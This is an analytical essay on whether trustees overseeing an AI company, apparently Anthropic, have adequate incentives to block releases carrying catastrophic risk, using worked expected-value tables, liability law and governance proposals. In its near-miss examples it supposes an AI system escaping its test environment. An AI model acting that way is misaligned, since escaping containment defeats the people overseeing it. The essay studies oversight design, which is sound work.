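But judges work under checks that trustees mostly lack. Opposing lawyers bring them evidence and point out each other's mistakes. Judges usually explain important decisions in public, and a higher court can reverse them. Cases are also brought to judges, while a trustee has to discover that there is something to decide and depends on the company for most of what she knows. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic may withhold information from its trustees for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

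Trustees are also less independent than judges. A trustee on a one-year term who might later work for the company has something to lose by annoying people, even though she owns no stock. The comparison with judges therefore supports giving trustees no financial stake only if they also get something like a judge's job security, access to evidence and duty to give reasons.

### Harm beyond any penalty

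*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people take too many risks and too little care when they could do more harm than they can pay for. One of its examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI company worth $500 billion would be in the same position if its products could do trillions of dollars of damage.

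The problem is smaller when people are liable only for carelessness. Suppose someone has $30,000 in savings. A precaution would take effort she values at $1,000 and cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so she ought to take it. If she is liable for every accident, the precaution reduces her expected loss by only $900 (3 percent of $30,000), and she skips it. If she is liable only when she failed to take the precaution, taking it removes her entire 5 percent risk of losing $30,000, which is worth $1,500 to her, so she takes it.

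Directors are liable only for certain kinds of fault, so a rule about AI safety could influence even a director with modest savings, but only if the rule specified what precautions a board must take and insurance left her with some of the cost.

Reputation, liability and career concerns don't work as incentives for a disaster that kills everyone or destroys the institutions that impose penalties. No court would be left to award damages and no company would be looking for directors, so raising the penalty from $1 million to $1 billion would make no difference. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil sees the same gap in the liability of AI companies, arguing in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

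A trustee who prevents a catastrophe will rarely be able to prove it, because outsiders see only the delayed product and the lost revenue. Even if they could learn what would have happened, a trustee who blocked a hundred releases, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, would seem to have been wrong about 99 times. Prat's remedy for conformity, letting outsiders see how decisions turned out, therefore works badly when the danger is real but rare.

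### A release with a 1 percent risk

Suppose that a trustee has the power to block a release that carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, including her, and that blocking it would remove this danger. It would also certainly cost her some of her standing. Colleagues would stop recommending her and some friends would stop calling, which is as bad for her as losing $200,000. She values her own life at $10 million, in the sense that she would accept a 1 percent chance of dying in return for $100,000. American regulators use figures of roughly this size. Her private gain from blocking is then

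chance of catastrophe × value of her life = 1% × $10 million = $100,000

This is less than $200,000, so a trustee who cared only about herself would let the release go ahead. But the release means 80 million expected deaths, 1 percent of eight billion people. Her own life is at stake, but it is only one of those eight billion, and she alone bears the loss of standing.

The table shows how a purely selfish trustee would choose at other levels of risk and for other losses of standing.

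| Chance of catastrophe | Her gain from blocking | Would lose $20,000 | Would lose $200,000 | Would lose $1 million | Expected deaths if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | Releases | Releases | Releases | 8 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | Blocks | Releases | Releases | 80 million |
| 5% | $500,000 | Blocks | Blocks | Releases | 400 million |
| 20% | $2 million | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | 1.6 billion |

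With $200,000 to lose, she would block a release only if the risk were above 1 in 50. Suppose the delay would cost everyone else $10 billion and every life is worth $10 million. Humanity would then gain from blocking any release with a risk above about 1 in 8 million. She would therefore allow every release with a risk between 1 in 8 million and 1 in 50, even though humanity would be better off if she blocked them.

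Delay can also lead to deaths. If the model would save 100,000 people during the delay, blocking it would save more lives than it lost only if the risk were above 1 in 80,000. At a 1 percent risk, blocking would still save more lives, but at a very small risk it may not.

Hardly anyone is as selfish as this trustee. To make up the missing $100,000, she would only have to value each of the 80 million expected deaths at about an eighth of a cent. Almost any concern for other people is enough, as long as she believes the 1 percent figure.

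Whether a director believes an estimate of the risk is probably the most important question in practice, because experts will disagree about the figure. One may put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at one in a million. If the model would save 100,000 lives, she should block it if the first expert is right and release it if the second is. If blocking it would lose her $200,000, she has a reason to find the second expert more convincing, perhaps without noticing. A large shareholding would give her another such reason. This is a strong argument for giving her no financial stake in the decision, but it also means she needs protection against losing her standing.

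Blocking the release may not remove all the danger. Fried and Reiter expect other companies to rush into profitable projects that a careful company has abandoned, and suggest that key engineers might take the work elsewhere. If a rival were about to release a similar model, so that blocking removed only a tenth of the risk, blocking would still prevent 8 million expected deaths, but the trustee's own gain would fall to $10,000.

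### Adding smaller disasters and near misses

No penalty imposed after everyone's death could change these figures. But courts and employers would survive less severe failures. Suppose this release also has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller disaster that kills a thousand people, and a 20 percent chance of a near miss, such as an AI system that escapes from its test environment but does little damage. After the smaller disaster, a court could take the trustee's $1 million in savings. After a near miss, she would lose work and standing worth $400,000.

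| Outcome of the release | Chance | Her loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Smaller disaster | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Near miss | 20% | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | | | $230,000 |

She can now expect to lose $230,000 by approving the release and $200,000 by blocking it, so she will block it even if she is selfish.

These figures hold only if outsiders are certain to blame her. If the chance were 50%, her expected loss would fall to $165,000 and she would approve. The real chance may be even lower, because outsiders find it hard to trace a bad outcome to a trustee.

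Penalties for smaller failures can also lead people to prevent only those failures. Suppose the company adds a filter that stops the near misses but does nothing about the 1 percent risk. The trustee's expected loss falls to $150,000, so she approves the release, even though the expected deaths are still 80 million.

### Overseers who do too much

Critics of overseers like Anthropic's trustees usually say they will give in to the people who want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter think these overseers may also do too much, because investors cannot easily replace them and they have no incentive to pursue the mission well. In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The next year Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. The directors had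 harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter describe OpenAI's 2023 board in the same terms. The board nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. But two companies provide very little evidence, and owning stock might not have given either board better judgment about its mission. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

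Trustees should not face harsher consequences for blocking releases, because this would discourage sound refusals along with foolish ones. In the earlier example, a needless delay costs $10 billion and a wrong approval means 80 million expected deaths, so a trustee should accept many false alarms. But if she blocks too many harmless releases, employees or investors may find a way to remove her before a dangerous one arrives.

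Fried and Reiter expect investors to use Anthropic's shareholder override mainly against unreasonable trustees and not when humanity is really at risk. But investors would have to know which situation they were in, and they and the trustees would probably disagree about that.

### Published reasons

A trustee who blocks a release could publish her evidence and reasons, and a trustee who disagreed could publish a dissent. Outsiders could then judge the decision by what she knew at the time, without waiting to see whether a disaster happens. If this cut a trustee's loss of standing from $200,000 to $80,000, even a purely selfish one would block the release with a 1 percent risk.

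Anthropic plans to issue a public benefit report every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. According to loops, the trust doesn't have to make public filings of its own, so it can largely choose what to disclose. Requiring trustees to give reasons for important decisions would be more useful, because they would have to explain themselves even when it was awkward.

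Publishing some evidence about a dangerous model would help people misuse it, and publishing directors' votes may encourage the conformity that Prat described.

Forecasts could help with this if trustees published them too. Outsiders cannot check a 1 percent estimate of catastrophe by waiting for results. Even if a trustee correctly gave each of 100 releases a 1 percent risk, there would be a 37 percent chance of no catastrophe. But near misses are common enough for outsiders to check forecasts of them. If she correctly gave each of ten releases a 20 percent chance of a near miss, about two should have one, and the chance that none would is only 11 percent. A careful trustee could therefore build a reputation before any catastrophe, although only releases that went ahead would test her forecasts.

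### Longer terms and bans on later jobs

A longer term would make a trustee less dependent on the colleagues who decide whether to reappoint her, and a six-year term without reappointment would remove that dependence. The Chinese evidence supports this, since directors who could still win another term were less likely to dissent. But a passive or reckless trustee would also stay for six years unless the others could remove her for good cause.

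A long term doesn't protect directors if someone else can change its length. In December 2025 Magnum, the new owner of Ben & Jerry's, imposed a nine-year limit on the brand's independent directors and counted the years they had already served. This made the board's chair and two other directors ineligible, and they have challenged the change in court.

A trustee who cannot be reappointed will soon need other work, so a fixed term makes a job at the company more tempting. Cuéllar's move to Anthropic showed that trustees can get such jobs. If the trustee in the example stands to lose $200,000 by blocking a release, and $150,000 of that is her chance of a job at the company, banning trustees from taking such jobs would reduce her loss to $50,000. Ignoring smaller disasters, she would then block any release with a risk above 0.5 percent, instead of 2 percent.

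Holmström and Milgrom's model provides some support for a ban. They found that an employer should restrict outside activities most severely when performance in the main job is hard to measure. They had in mind private business on company time, but a trustee who spends her term pleasing a future employer is a similar case.

A ban would also make the post less attractive to mid-career experts, who have the most to give up. The company would lose the chance to hire people who understand the trust's concerns. And unless the ban covered rival AI companies and major investors, others who wanted the release to go ahead could still reward a trustee. A ban of a few years, with higher fixed pay to compensate, would keep most of the benefit with smaller drawbacks.

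### Protection for refusals and deferred pay

Investors have more reason to sue over a refusal than over an approval that made them money, so a trustee or director may need explicit protection when she refuses. OpenAI Group's charter already gives directors this protection for decisions about safety and security. It requires them to consider only the mission in those decisions, and Fried and Reiter report that a director who does so has no liability "whatsoever" for it. A director who approved a dangerous release to protect profits could not easily use this defense.

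Anthropic's directors have no such instruction, and its trust's purpose includes pursuing profit as well as the mission. Anthropic could protect trustees from lawsuits if they refuse a release in good faith and explain why in writing. The written reasons matter because this protection might shelter a refusal based on poor evidence. Trustees could still lose friends or face an employee revolt, which probably worry most of them more than a lawsuit does.

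Deferred pay would address a different problem, which is that a trustee may leave before the harm becomes visible. Suppose the company held back half of a $50,000 fee each year for ten years, and the trustee would forfeit it all if something she had approved led to a serious disaster. After ten years she would have $250,000 at stake. If a proposal carried a 5 percent chance of a smaller disaster, the deferred pay would add $12,500 to her incentive to block it, which is too little to matter much beside a $200,000 loss of standing.

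Larger sums of deferred pay would influence a director more, but they would also give her more reason to hide evidence of a disaster. If the company held the money, she would lose it in a bankruptcy, so she might resist a costly delay. Having an outside custodian hold the money would avoid this problem. Deferred pay would not deter her from risking human extinction because, like any later penalty, it could not be imposed afterward.

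### Making companies pay for near misses

A trustee's job would be easier if the people asking for a release had more reason to be careful. Weil proposes that courts make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal those risks. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes these accidents as "nearly catastrophic".

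Suppose, as a simplified example, that a flaw in a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, which no company could pay for. The expected harm is $10 billion. The same flaw has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident with $100 million of damage, which the company can pay for. If a court would add $200 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the company's expected punitive damages would be $10 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The company would then have a financial reason to treat the catastrophe as seriously as it deserves.

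If a company had to pay punitive damages, a trustee without stock would pay nothing, but the executives and investors would lose a great deal. If that prospect made them want to delay a risky release too, she could oppose it without losing her standing. Punitive damages could therefore strengthen a trustee's oversight without giving her a financial stake.

The plan depends heavily on a smaller accident happening first. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for risks that are unlikely to give such a warning. He also concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might prevent the smaller accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, like the company that added a filter in the earlier example. He would therefore give the most weight to kinds of harm that companies can reduce only by also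 reducing the larger danger.

A company worth $50 billion also could not pay $200 billion, which is the problem Shavell described. For the release with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected cost at $10 million a life is $800 trillion, and no company could pay even a small part of that. An award of $200 billion on top of $100 million in compensation would also face constitutional objections, because the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

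Weil would also make developers liable for harm even when they had been careful, and require them to carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous abilities, according to Harvard (2026). Shavell (2005) notes that compulsory insurance would help victims collect compensation, but he warned in his earlier paper that it can make companies less careful if insurers cannot observe how careful they are. A utility with $200 million of its own at risk might pay for extra safety inspections, but drop them once a $1 billion policy covered the loss. Insurers of AI companies would need to know enough about the models to charge more for dangerous ones.

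### Rules for every company

Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, so that safety depends less on whether individual overseers are brave enough to object. The committee would be responsible for asking about danger, but its members could still be too friendly with management or too afraid of losing their seats to do so.

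Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a new type of Delaware company with two boards, adapted from the German system. One board would manage the company and the other would oversee its technology, and AI systems would have to pass checks during development. If a model needed the technical board's approval to go ahead, a member with doubts could withhold her approval. She would attract less blame than a trustee who has to step in to stop a release that everyone else expects. However, members might come to treat approval as routine, especially if years passed without an accident.

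Rules that cover every company would also reduce the danger that a rival releases what a careful company has blocked. Tallarita argued in 2023 that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic AI risk and that governments must. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) summarizes his view that a board could do nothing useful once AI had become uncontrollable. In November 2026, Tallarita was still discussing what would make a company's safety commitments last when they conflict with profit, in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026).

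Fried and Reiter think governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly, and for that reason see some value in overseers inside the companies. Government safety officials also work for fixed salaries, own no stock in the companies they regulate and may later want jobs there. Unlike a trustee, a regulator can demand evidence and apply the same rule to every company, but it would still have to persuade its staff to look for danger and say no.
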